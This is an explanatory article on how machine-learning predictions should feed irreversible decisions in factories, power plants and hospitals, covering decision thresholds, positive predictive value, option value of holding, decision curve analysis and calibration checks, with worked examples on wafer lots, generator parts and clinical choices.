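# When a machine-learning prediction drives a decision that cannot be undone: reliability in industry, infrastructure and medicine

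## What makes a decision irreversible, and where does the model come in?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that estimates something unknown from patterns in past data. Chip factories use such models to estimate whether a batch is defective, power companies to estimate how soon a machine part will fail, and hospitals to estimate whether a patient will recover. People then act on the estimate, and usually they can correct a mistake the next day. But some actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects, or can do so only with far more money or effort than the action itself took. Crushing the batch and switching off a ventilator are examples. People have to do all the checking before they take such an action.

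### From prediction to action

A prediction is a claim about the world, such as a 20% chance that a bearing fails within a month. A decision is a choice among options based on that claim, and the action is what someone then does with the bearing. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) describes the problem with four quantities: a hidden state s (the bearing's true condition), an observation o (its vibration readings), an action a (replace it or leave it), and a utility u(s, a), which measures how good the outcome is when the action is a and the true state is s. Nobody sees s before choosing, so someone who cares about the average result should calculate each action's average utility over the possible states, weighting each state by its probability given o, and take the action with the highest average.

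The model supplies only the probabilities, so the utilities (how good or bad each outcome would be) have to come from other information, such as the price of a spare part, the cost of an outage or a patient's wishes. Two plants with the same model and the same 20% predicted probability of failure may be right to act differently, because the decision threshold, the probability above which they act, depends on what each stands to lose. A good prediction can also lead to a bad action if someone misjudges how much damage a failure would do or a technician opens the wrong machine.

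Organisations connect the model to the action in three ways. The output may be advice, as when an engineer reads the 20%, checks the maintenance log and decides whether to order a new bearing. It may set a default, so that the order goes out at noon unless somebody cancels it. Or it may trigger the action without human approval, as when software on a production line sends a part to the crusher.

The June 2022 draft of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* makes finer distinctions, with four levels for nuclear plants. At "insight", the software helps with optimisation or business processes that do not affect plant safety. At "collaboration", algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety, and a person checks them and carries them out. At "operation", algorithms decide and act under human oversight, and at "fully autonomous" they do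 so without it. Insight and collaboration are both forms of advice, while a default that a person may override belongs roughly under operation. The NRC expects that higher levels may need more regulatory scrutiny. It also distinguishes autonomy from automation. An automated reactor protection system acts by itself when a measurement passes a limit that engineers set in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. Engineers use the older, fixed-rule approach for many interlocks, which are separate devices or rules that block an unsafe action whatever the model's output.

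For an irreversible action, the practical difference between these arrangements is how long people have to object. If the model only advises, nothing happens until a person acts. If its output is the default, the action goes ahead unless someone objects before it starts. If its output triggers the action directly, people can object only while the system is being designed.

A model can help cause harm even when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains when companies must report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act. These incidents include indirect harm, such as when a physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision because an AI system wrongly analysed a medical image.

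### Degrees of irreversibility

Few actions are simply reversible or irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on software agents built on language models, sorts actions into four classes that also fit physical work fairly well. Some actions, such as reading a sensor, change nothing and need no undoing. Others have an exact inverse, which usually takes little effort. For example, a worker who moves a batch to a quarantine shelf can move it back. A third class has no exact inverse, but somebody can compensate for the action with some effort or expense. A utility that replaced a healthy part cannot recover the hours of the outage, but it can keep the old part as a spare. The fourth class consists of actions that nobody can compensate for.

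Most industrial actions probably fall in the compensable class, but the class is so broad that a plant manager learns little from the label. The manager also needs to know how much recovery costs, how long it takes and how likely it is to work.

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, show that the cost of undoing an action can depend on chance. In their example of a shopping program, every step costs 1 unit except returning goods, which costs 10. Putting an item in the basket can always be undone in a single step, at a cost of 1. Once an order has been placed and the goods have shipped, getting back to a full basket and no order takes a return (10), a new search (1) and a new attempt to add the item (1). But the item may become unavailable during that last step, and the search then has to start again, possibly many times. Undoing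 the order therefore costs at least 12, with no upper limit.

Canonaco and colleagues' framework contains no probabilities, but one is easy to add. If each attempt to add the item succeeds with probability q, the average cost of recovery is 10 + 2/q, which is about 12.2 when q is 90% and 30 when q is 10%. The lowest possible cost is 12 in both cases. They suggest that an action may warrant human approval whenever it lacks an acceptable guaranteed bound on the cost of reversal, even if the lowest possible cost is small. A factory manager's estimate that "we can usually get a replacement in two weeks" does not provide such a bound, because it describes only the favourable case.

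An action can be irreversible even when recovery is certain, if recovery takes long enough. A utility can in principle rebuild a wrecked substation, but the European Commission's draft definition would treat the disruption as irreversible if repair or replacement takes years. The draft also lists damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, the loss of specialised equipment that is not readily available, the contamination of water, soil or air, and the loss of records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably reconstruct. The definition is meant for reporting incidents and applies to harm to critical infrastructure, not to every decision with serious consequences.

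People may not know at the time whether an action they have taken can be undone. The AI Act gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report an ordinary serious incident. If the company cannot tell on the second day whether the damage is irreversible, the European Commission still wants an initial report.

How reversible an action is also depends on the design of the process around it. *Revisable by Design* argues that once an agent has taken a compensable action, no algorithm can avoid the cost of undoing it. The remedy is to change the tools beforehand or move the irreversible step later in the workflow. In a factory, a quarantine shelf lets workers set an item aside now and scrap it later. This is a hold, which postpones an irreversible action while more information comes in. Economists since Arrow and Fisher in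 1974 have put a value on keeping a choice open in this way, as *Metis AI* (2026) recounts.

### A wafer lot, a generator and a patient

Chips start as wafers, thin discs of silicon that move through a factory in groups called lots. Suppose a model estimates from process measurements that a lot is defective, and the factory scraps it, losing the material and weeks of processing. The factory can probably recover by starting another lot, but this is slow and expensive. Holding the lot instead would take up some storage space and delay delivery.

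Doing nothing can also be the irreversible choice. If the operator of a generator replaces a part that was sound, it wastes the part and shuts the generator down unnecessarily. If it leaves a part that then fails, the failure may wreck the generator, and a new one may take a long time to arrive. The same can happen in a hospital. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor who then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

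Withdrawing life support is the extreme case. A clinical team may consider it when a model and other tests suggest that an unconscious patient will not recover. Withdrawal usually leads to death, for which nothing can compensate. Continuing life support lets the team withdraw it later, but places significant burdens on the patient and family.

Simeone notes that the available actions may include abstention, which passes the decision to a person or another system, and "safe" actions, whose results are acceptable in every state consistent with the observation. Putting an item on a quarantine shelf is nearly a safe action, and continuing treatment may be one for a while. For the generator, it depends on whether the operator can take the machine off line without causing trouble elsewhere on the grid. If not, waiting carries risk, as the other options do.

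### How many alarms are true

In the factory example, the prediction "this lot is defective" is a positive, or an alarm. A false positive is an alarm on a sound lot, and a false negative is a defective lot that sets off no alarm. Sensitivity is the share of defective lots that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of sound lots that do not. The base rate is the share of all lots that are defective.

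Suppose the base rate is 1%, the sensitivity 90% and the specificity 95%. Out of 10,000 lots, 100 are defective and 9,900 are sound. The model flags 90 of the defective lots (90%) and 495 of the sound ones (5%).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct: 90 out of 585, or about 15%. A factory that scrapped every flagged lot would destroy 495 good ones to get rid of 90 bad ones. In general form:

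PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The PPV is low despite the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity because sound lots outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the sound lots produces more false alarms than there are correct ones. To reach a PPV of 90% with the same sensitivity and base rate, the model could raise only 10 false alarms among the 9,900 sound lots, a specificity of about 99.9%.

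PPV therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the model. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be about 95% in a test set where half the lots were defective, and 67% where 10% were. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is no better a guide. This model is right in 9,495 of 10,000 cases, or 95%, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99%.

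The action that follows an alarm determines which of these errors does permanent damage. It is the false positive when the alarm leads to scrapping, and the false negative for the generator, where an alarm means "this part will fail". If a positive means "this patient will not recover" and doctors withdraw life support because of it, a false positive leads to the death of someone who might have lived. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, defines safety risk as a function of both the frequency and the severity of harm, so ten missed failures can easily outweigh 495 needless inspections.

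### What stands behind a probability

Most models produce a probability, and the alarm goes off when it passes a threshold. These probabilities can be good or bad in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% probability have the outcome.

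A model can be well calibrated but rank cases poorly, or the reverse. Simeone points out that a predictor which ignores the observation and always returns the base rate is perfectly calibrated. In the factory, it would give every lot a 1% chance of being defective, which matches the overall frequency but doesn't help anyone choose which lot to scrap. Conversely, halving every probability from a good model makes the probabilities wrong but doesn't change the ranking. Checking calibration takes data and some care.

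Even a calibrated prediction of 20% is uncertain for two reasons. The first is noise in the world, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. If two bearings have identical readings, one may fail and the other may not, and no amount of past data will show which. The second is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The developers had a limited number of past cases, so the 20% may itself be off.

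The size of the second effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the 20% is just the failure rate among n earlier bearings with the same readings. For two possible outcomes, a bound that Simeone gives puts the true rate within

r = √((2 ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

of the observed one, except with probability δ. Set δ to 5%. If 5 bearings out of 25 failed, r is about 0.30, and the true rate could be anything from 0 to 50%. If 2,000 out of 10,000 failed, r is about 0.015, and the true rate lies between 18.5% and 21.5%. (The bound is cautious. Sharper methods would narrow the wide range, though it would stay wide.) A plant that replaces bearings at 30% can wait with some confidence when 10,000 cases stand behind the number. With 25 it cannot tell which side of its own threshold it is on.

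More past cases reduce the lack of knowledge but not the noise. Simeone defines aleatoric uncertainty as what remains for a given observation, so what counts as noise depends on what has been measured. A technician who opens the casing makes a new observation, and may find that one of two seemingly identical bearings is cracked and the other is sound. A hold can therefore help even when more training data would not.

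A calculation of this sort does not account for some kinds of ignorance. Training adjusts a model until its errors on past data are small, and the National Academies stress that even zero error on those data would not guarantee anything about new cases. A model is also untrustworthy on inputs unlike those in its training data, and existing methods have difficulty detecting such inputs. A model trained on one manufacturer's bearings may return 20% for another's, and a user could not tell from that figure that the training data included no relevant cases.

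## How certain must a prediction be before anyone acts on it?

Assume that a model's probabilities are correct. A plant has one finished batch, the model gives a 20% chance that it is bad, and the manager has to scrap it or ship it today. Scrapping a good batch costs $100,000. Shipping a bad one costs $900,000, because customers return it and claim damages. Scrapping a bad batch or shipping a good one costs nothing.

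The batch has an 80% chance of being good, so the expected loss from scrapping it (the average over many such batches) is 0.8 × 100 = 80. The expected loss from shipping it is 0.2 × 900 = 180. The manager should therefore scrap it, even though it is probably good.

### The threshold formula

In general, let p be the probability that the action is the right one, A the cost of acting wrongly and B the cost of failing to act. Acting loses (1 − p) × A on average, and not acting loses p × B. Acting is therefore better when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to

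p > A / (A + B)

For the batch, the decision threshold is 100 / (100 + 900) = 0.1, or 10%. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both does not change the threshold.

| Cost of acting wrongly (A) | Cost of failing to act (B) | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 99% |

When a decision is irreversible, how sure people must be depends on which mistake would do the permanent damage. They should require a high probability before taking an action that does permanent damage if the prediction is wrong, but they should act on a fairly small probability when the permanent damage would come from failing to act.

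Doctors use the same arithmetic, often working backwards from the risk at which they would act to how they weigh the two possible errors. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor deciding whether to biopsy a man whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. If the doctor would do the biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive cancer but not below, the odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

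A and B are extra losses compared with the right choice, so any loss from the right choice itself has to be subtracted. *A Decision Theoretic Approach To Optimizing Machine Learning Decisions with Prediction Uncertainty* (Field and Darling, 2022) gives an example from computer security, with invented losses. Allowing an employee to visit a harmless web address has a loss of 0, and blocking it has a loss of 5. Allowing a malicious one has a loss of 20, and blocking it has a loss of 1. A is therefore 5 − 0 = 5 and B is 20 − 1 = 19, so the program should block an address when the chance that it is malicious exceeds 5/(5 + 19), or about 21%.

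The threshold also depends on how well the action works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg describe a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. For a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point but adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so 10% is the lowest risk at which the drug makes sense. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. Similarly, replacing a machine part is worth less if the new part may also fail.

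### Adding a hold

Now suppose the manager can hold the batch and test it at a total cost of 10, including storage. The test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. She will scrap the batch if the test is positive and ship it if the test is negative.

| Batch and test result | Probability | Action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, positive | 18% | Scrap | 0 |
| Bad, negative | 2% | Ship | 900 |
| Good, positive | 8% | Scrap | 100 |
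| Good, negative | 72% | Ship | 0 |

The expected loss from errors is 0.02 × 900 + 0.08 × 100 = 26. Adding 10 for the test brings the total to 36, compared with 80 for scrapping the batch at once. The test helps because its two results lead to different actions. A positive result raises the chance that the batch is bad from 20% to 69%, and a negative one lowers it to 2.7%, below the 10% threshold.

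The value of information is how much expected loss falls when someone chooses after seeing the information instead of before. Here the test lowers expected loss from 80 to 26, so the manager should pay up to 54 for it. A perfect test would be worth 80.

For other values of p, the expected loss is 20 + 80p for holding, 100 − 100p for scrapping at once, and 900p for shipping at once. Holding has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 2.4% and 44%. Being able to hold and test, instead of having to choose today, therefore raises the manager's threshold for scrapping at once from 10% to about 44%.

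### Why ignoring the hold makes people act too early

Economists worked out the general version of this argument for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper that year, considered projects that permanently destroy a natural area whose value people will understand better later. A standard cost-benefit analysis replaces the uncertain future benefits with their expected values and approves the project if the total is positive. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits he did this himself. The method leaves out that if the area still exists next year, people can choose again with better information. Arrow and Fisher called the value of that information quasi-option value.

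Fisher's derivation compares making the later choice before and after learning the true benefits. People who choose afterwards get the larger benefit in every case, so their average is E[max(develop, preserve)]. People who choose beforehand get only the larger of the two averages, max(E[develop], E[preserve]). The first quantity is at least as large as the second, because people can always ignore what they learned and choose as they would have without it. The difference is the quasi-option value, which does not depend on people disliking risk. In the batch example it is 54, the value of the test.

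Dixit and Pindyck reached a similar result for business investment in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), and Fisher restates their model of a factory that makes one item a year forever. Suppose the factory costs 1,000 to build and can never be resold. The item sells for 100 this year, and from next year its price will be permanently either 150 or 50, with equal probability. At a 10% discount rate, building now brings in revenue worth 1,100 on average, a profit of 100, so under the usual rule the firm should build. But if the firm waits a year, it can see the new price and build only if the price has risen. It then makes a profit of 650 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth about 295 today, so waiting is better than building now.

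Fisher argued that the two theories measure the same thing. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explained the difference. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait (54 for the batch). Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much waiting reduces the expected loss compared with the best immediate choice (80 − 36 = 44). A positive quasi-option value alone is not a reason to wait. If holding the batch cost 60 instead of 10, the quasi-option value would still be 54, but the expected loss from holding would be 86, compared with 80 from scrapping, so the manager should scrap at once.

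Traeger also gives the exact condition for acting now. The net present value of acting, meaning its advantage over never acting, must exceed the quasi-option value plus the "simple option value", which is the benefit of being able to act later even if no information arrives. Suppose keeping the batch costs 10 whatever happens next. Never scrapping it has an expected loss of 190, so scrapping now has an advantage of 110. Being able to scrap tomorrow without a test would reduce the expected loss from 190 to 90, giving a simple option value of 100. The test adds a quasi-option value of 54. The total of 154 is more than 110, so the manager should hold the batch.

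Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone acts. The argument for waiting is weaker when people learn mainly by acting. If a manufacturer can find out how a new product ages only by shipping some of it, it will learn very little by keeping every batch in the warehouse.

### Comparing models at the threshold that matters

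A plant choosing between two models should compare them at its own threshold, because a model that is good at one threshold may be poor at another. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method that needs only the threshold and the data on which the models were tested. Vickers and Elkin first applied it to an irreversible choice, whether to remove the seminal vesicles, a pair of glands near the prostate, from a patient with prostate cancer. The cancer sometimes invades these glands, but pathologists can confirm this only after surgery, so the surgeon has to rely on a predicted probability, as *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains. Removing the glands may cause long-term incontinence, and leaving them in when they contain cancer may let the cancer return.

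The method scores a model by its net benefit. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the formula, where n is the number of cases and t is the threshold:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the weight given to a false alarm relative to a correct alarm. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one correct alarm.

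The chip factory's existing model raised 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones on 10,000 lots, of which 100 were defective. A rival model with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity would raise 70 correct alarms and 99 false ones on the same lots. The table shows net benefit per 10,000 lots. Scrapping nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | Existing model | Rival model | Scrap every lot |
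|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 68 | −102 |
| 10% | 35 | 59 | −1,000 |
| 20% | −34 | 45 | −2,375 |

If a missed defect is 49 times as bad as a wasted lot (a threshold of 2%), the factory should keep its model. If it is 9 times as bad (10%), the rival is better, and if it is 4 times as bad (20%), the existing model is worse than having no model. The models are the same in every row, so the verdict changes only because of how bad one error is relative to the other.

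A score of 35 is as good as catching 35 defective lots with no false alarms. With the batch costs of 100 and 900, scrapping every lot the existing model flags prevents losses of 81,000 and wastes 49,500, a net gain of 31,500 (35 × 900). So it can pay even though only 15% of the alarms are correct. At these costs, it pays whenever the PPV is above 10%.

A decision curve is a graph of net benefit over a range of thresholds, with lines for acting in every case and in none. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models. Their AUROCs were 0.67 and 0.61, on a measure of discrimination where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model with the higher AUROC was somewhat miscalibrated, so it was hard to tell whether a doctor should use either. The decision curve showed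 that neither model had a higher net benefit than a biopsy for every man with a suspicious blood test, unless the threshold was above 30%. Few men would want to wait until their risk was that high before having a biopsy.

Some researchers use decision curves to find the thresholds at which a model does well, then recommend those thresholds to patients, a mistake that Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg describe as frequent. The harm from each kind of error has to determine the threshold before anyone looks at the curve. Researchers also have to draw the curve from data that were not used to build the model. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues note that a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, a tenth of whom have the outcome, will typically have an AUROC of about 0.70 on those same patients, and a decision curve drawn from their data could make the model look useful.

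Net benefit can include the cost of a hold. The analyst estimates how many cases it would be worth putting through a perfect test to find one bad one, and subtracts 1 divided by that number. For the batch test, the number is 900 / 10 = 90, so the analyst subtracts 1/90. If every batch has a 20% chance of being bad, testing them all has a net benefit of 0.16 after the subtraction, and scrapping them all has a net benefit of 0.111. Multiplying the difference by 900 gives a saving of 44 per batch, the same as before.

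*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures for medical models and lists only a few as essential to report: the AUROC, plots of calibration and of the predicted probabilities, and a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve.

### Unknown and unlimited costs

One objection is that nobody knows A and B. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, says that the gains and losses are impossible to measure in most applications.

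Anyone who acts on a prediction makes an assumption about how bad each possible mistake would be. A manager who scraps a batch with a 20% risk of being defective is behaving as if shipping a defective batch were at least four times as bad as scrapping a good one, even if she has never thought about it. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg argue that a model cannot help with a decision if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low.

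A rough range is often enough. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* evaluates its model at thresholds from 5% to 20%. The lower end is above the usual rate of bleeding after the operation (0.8% to 3.5%), and above the upper end it would be unreasonable not to intervene. For the batch, the manager can work out the cost at which the decision changes. At p = 20%, scrapping beats shipping if shipping a bad batch costs more than 400, and the manager may be sure that it does without knowing whether the cost is 600 or 1,500. Holding is the best option for any cost between 100 and 3,100, so that choice depends even less on the exact figure.

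The decision is harder when an error could do unlimited harm. *Metis AI* argues that optimisation is then the wrong approach, and that a system built to maximise expected value will commit itself too early. It cites Arrow and Fisher, and Dixit and Pindyck, but their work supports only part of this claim, because they calculate expected values too. Traeger's decision-maker also maximises expected welfare throughout, and she waits because her calculation includes the choice she will have later. The early commitment comes from leaving out that later choice and treating the decision as now or never.

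The formula also gives a sensible answer when only one loss is unlimited. As A grows, the threshold approaches 100%, which amounts to a ban on acting on the model's prediction. Engineers can enforce that ban with an interlock. The objection does hold when both errors are catastrophic, for example when a wrong shutdown and a missed failure could each kill people. A / (A + B) then has no value until someone judges how the two losses compare, which calculation alone can't settle. Very high thresholds are also hard to meet in practice, because showing that a model is right 99.99% of the time takes a great many past cases.

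### When the probability is itself in doubt

The 20% estimate may be wrong. Field and Darling suggest training the model many times, each time on a random resample of the same data, to see how much its prediction for a single case varies. Suppose half of these versions give the batch a 10% chance of being bad and the other half give 30%. If the manager trusts both halves equally, her decision stays the same because expected loss is linear in p. Scrapping has an expected loss of 90 at 10% and 70 at 30%, which averages to 80, the same as at 20%.

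Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues defend this approach in a 2023 paper for any choice that people cannot put off. Suppose someone has to catch a train, and past data suggest a 70% chance of making it on one bus and 67% on another. The difference is far from statistically significant, but if the buses are otherwise alike, the traveller should still take the first one. Doubt about the numbers is a reason to collect more data for the next trip. They also calculate how large a study would have to be if doctors insisted on statistical significance before using a prediction model. In their example, a model that spares 9 in 100 men a biopsy at the 10% threshold would need four or five times as many patients as the original 600, and at a 5% threshold even 250,000 would probably not be enough.

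This reply assumes that the manager has an average she believes in. She may have only a range. With a new supplier, for instance, the chance of a bad batch could be anywhere from 2% to 15%. The robust alternative is to calculate each option's expected loss at the probability in the range that is worst for that option, then choose the option with the lowest result.

| Option | Least favourable p | Expected loss there |
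|---|---|---|
| Ship | 15% | 135 |
| Scrap | 2% | 98 |
| Hold and test | 15% | 32 |

Holding the batch is best under either rule. If she could not hold it, the robust rule would have her scrap it, whereas the ordinary rule, applied at the midpoint of the range (8.5%), would have her ship it. Doubt therefore makes a robust decision-maker more likely to choose the action that can do less damage, even if another action looks more cautious. Here, that means destroying a batch that is very probably good.

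A stricter version drops probabilities within the range and uses a list of possible states. Simeone describes a decision-maker who cares about how large a loss she can rule out with, say, 95% probability, not the average loss. She needs a prediction set, which is a list of states that contains the true one with at least that probability. She then picks the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. Simeone proves that this gives her the best available guarantee if she uses the right set.

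At a 6% chance of a bad batch, a 95% set has to include both "good" and "bad". If she must choose at once, she compares the worst result of shipping, a loss of 900, with the worst result of scrapping, a loss of 100. She therefore scraps the batch, at an expected loss of 94, although shipping it would have an expected loss of only 54. At 4% the set can leave out "bad", and she ships. With only two states, her threshold is the 5% error rate she chose for the set, and the costs only determine which result is worst. A 10% error rate would have given her the threshold A / (A + B) again, so she has to consider the costs when she picks the error rate.

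Whether the extra 40 per batch is worth paying depends on how often the decision recurs. A plant that ships thousands of batches a year will get results close to the average, so paying the extra 40 each time would cost it a lot. A utility with one irreplaceable transformer gets a single outcome, and a guarantee about that outcome may matter more to it than the average.

### When waiting does the damage

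Delaying a decision often creates burdens and risks, and it has looked good so far partly because these were small. A machine may fail while engineers are still inspecting it, and a longer wait prolongs the burden on a patient on life support.

The calculation can include the risk that a part fails while the operator waits for an inspection. Suppose the decision is now about a generator part instead of a batch. Replacing a sound part costs 100, a failure costs 900, the chance that the part is faulty is 20%, and the inspection is as accurate as the batch test and also costs 10. Let f be the share of faulty parts that fail before the inspection is finished. The expected loss from waiting is 36 + 162f. Replacing the part at once still has an expected loss of 80, so waiting is better only if f is below about 27%. If a third of faulty parts would fail during the wait, the operator should replace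 the part now, even though it is probably sound.

Irreversibility can therefore be an argument for acting early. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that both the costs of an investment and the benefits at stake may be irreversible, and cites fishing fleets as a common example of spending that cannot be recovered. A country that delays protecting a fishery avoids spending money it could not get back, but it may lose the fish. Quasi-option value favours whichever action leaves more choices open, which is often, but not always, the one that looks like doing nothing.

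People can also use a hold to avoid deciding. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues recall that calls for further research served to delay curbs on tobacco and pollution, and they note that a doctor with a patient in the room cannot wait for the next paper. A hold is justified only if the information will arrive in time and at least one possible result would change the action. If the chance of a bad batch is above 50%, testing the batch would not change the action, because even after a negative result the chance would still be above 10% and the manager would scrap the batch anyway.

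## How do you check that a stated probability is right?

One batch cannot show whether a 20% prediction was right. The batch turns out either good or bad, and a 20% chance allows for both. The plant has to collect many batches with that prediction and count the bad ones. If the model is calibrated, about a fifth will be bad. In symbols, let Y be 1 for a bad batch and 0 for a good one, and let p̂ be the model's prediction. The model is perfectly calibrated if

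P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

Nobody can check exactly whether a stated probability is right. That would require knowing how often the predicted outcome occurs among cases given the same probability, but predictions can take any value between 0 and 1, so hardly any two cases get the same one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that no finite number of cases is enough to calculate this frequency. Analysts get round the problem by grouping cases with similar predictions into bins.

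### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose the plant checks 1,000 past batches and, to keep things simple, the model gave only four different predictions.

| Predicted chance of being bad | Batches | Bad batches expected | Bad batches found | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 12 | 2% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 30 | 15% |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | 45 | 30% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 30 | 60% |
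| Total | 1,000 | 117 | 117 | 11.7% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate in each bin against the bin's average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the model underestimated the risk in the 10% bin and overestimated it in the 80% bin, so the first point lies above the diagonal and the second lies below. The diagram does not show how many cases each point represents, so analysts often draw a histogram of the predictions underneath.

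The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between prediction and observed rate, weighted by the share of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed rate − average prediction|

For the table, this gives 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.02. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.20. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst error may matter more than the average.

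### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened (0 or 1), so lower is better. A 10% prediction scores 0.01 if the batch is good and 0.81 if it is bad. When all the cases in a bin have the same prediction, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = Σ w(p − o)² − Σ w(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here w is a bin's share of the cases, p its prediction, o its observed rate and ō the overall rate. The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how well the model separates risky batches from safe ones, and it lowers the score. The last term depends only on the overall rate. For the table, the score is 0.0025 − 0.0226 + 0.1033, or about 0.083.

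Miscalibration makes up only 3% of that total, and correcting it completely would reduce the score from 0.083 to 0.081. A low Brier score is therefore weak evidence of calibration, especially when the outcome is rare. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with Brier scores of 0.04 to 0.09 as reasonably calibrated. In the study's data, 10.3% of intensive-care stays involved sepsis, and predicting 10.3% for every stay would give a Brier score of 0.092.

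### Four levels of calibration

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. The first, mean calibration, requires only that the average prediction match the overall rate. The model in the table passes, with 117 bad batches expected and 117 found, because its errors at 10% and 80% cancel out.

Weak calibration also requires the predictions to be spread out by the right amount. Analysts convert each prediction to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a line that relates these to the outcomes. The slope should be 1 and the intercept 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk in general.

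Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked heart arteries, which researchers developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The slope was 0.63. The intercept was −1.04, which means the real odds of disease were on average about a third of the predicted odds. Blocked arteries were more common in Innsbruck (44%) than in the original data (31%), so anyone who compared only those rates would have expected the model to underestimate the risk.

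The definition at the start of this section is known as moderate calibration. Strong calibration requires the same agreement for every combination of the model's inputs, and Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian.

The difference between moderate and strong calibration can change a decision. Suppose half the batches with a 10% prediction come from supplier A, where 5% of them are bad, and half come from supplier B, where 15% are bad. The prediction is right for the whole group but wrong for each supplier. If scrapping a good batch costs $100,000 and shipping a bad one costs $900,000, then at 10% both choices have an expected loss of $90,000 per batch. A manager who looked at the supplier would ship A's batches at an expected loss of $45,000 and scrap B's at $85,000, an average of $65,000.

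Simeone proves that, among rules that use only the prediction, acting on a calibrated prediction as if it were the true probability is best on average. The example doesn't contradict this result, because the manager also uses the supplier's name.

### Why errors near the threshold matter most

With a threshold of 10%, the error at 80% in the table costs the plant nothing, because the plant would scrap those batches at 60% too. But suppose the model gives some batches 5% when the true rate is 15%. The manager ships them, at an expected loss of 0.15 × $900,000 = $135,000 per batch. The expected loss from scrapping them would have been 0.85 × $100,000 = $85,000, so the error costs $50,000 per batch.

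If 5% of all batches have this error and the model is right about the rest, the ECE is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which looks excellent. A plant that made 10,000 batches would still lose $25 million more than it had to.

The ECE limits only the average extra loss from wrong probabilities. A wrong probability changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the prediction and the true rate. The extra loss is then the distance from the threshold to the true rate, multiplied by the sum of the two costs. The average extra loss per batch therefore cannot exceed the true ECE times that sum. In this example the limit is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, and the actual average is 2.5.

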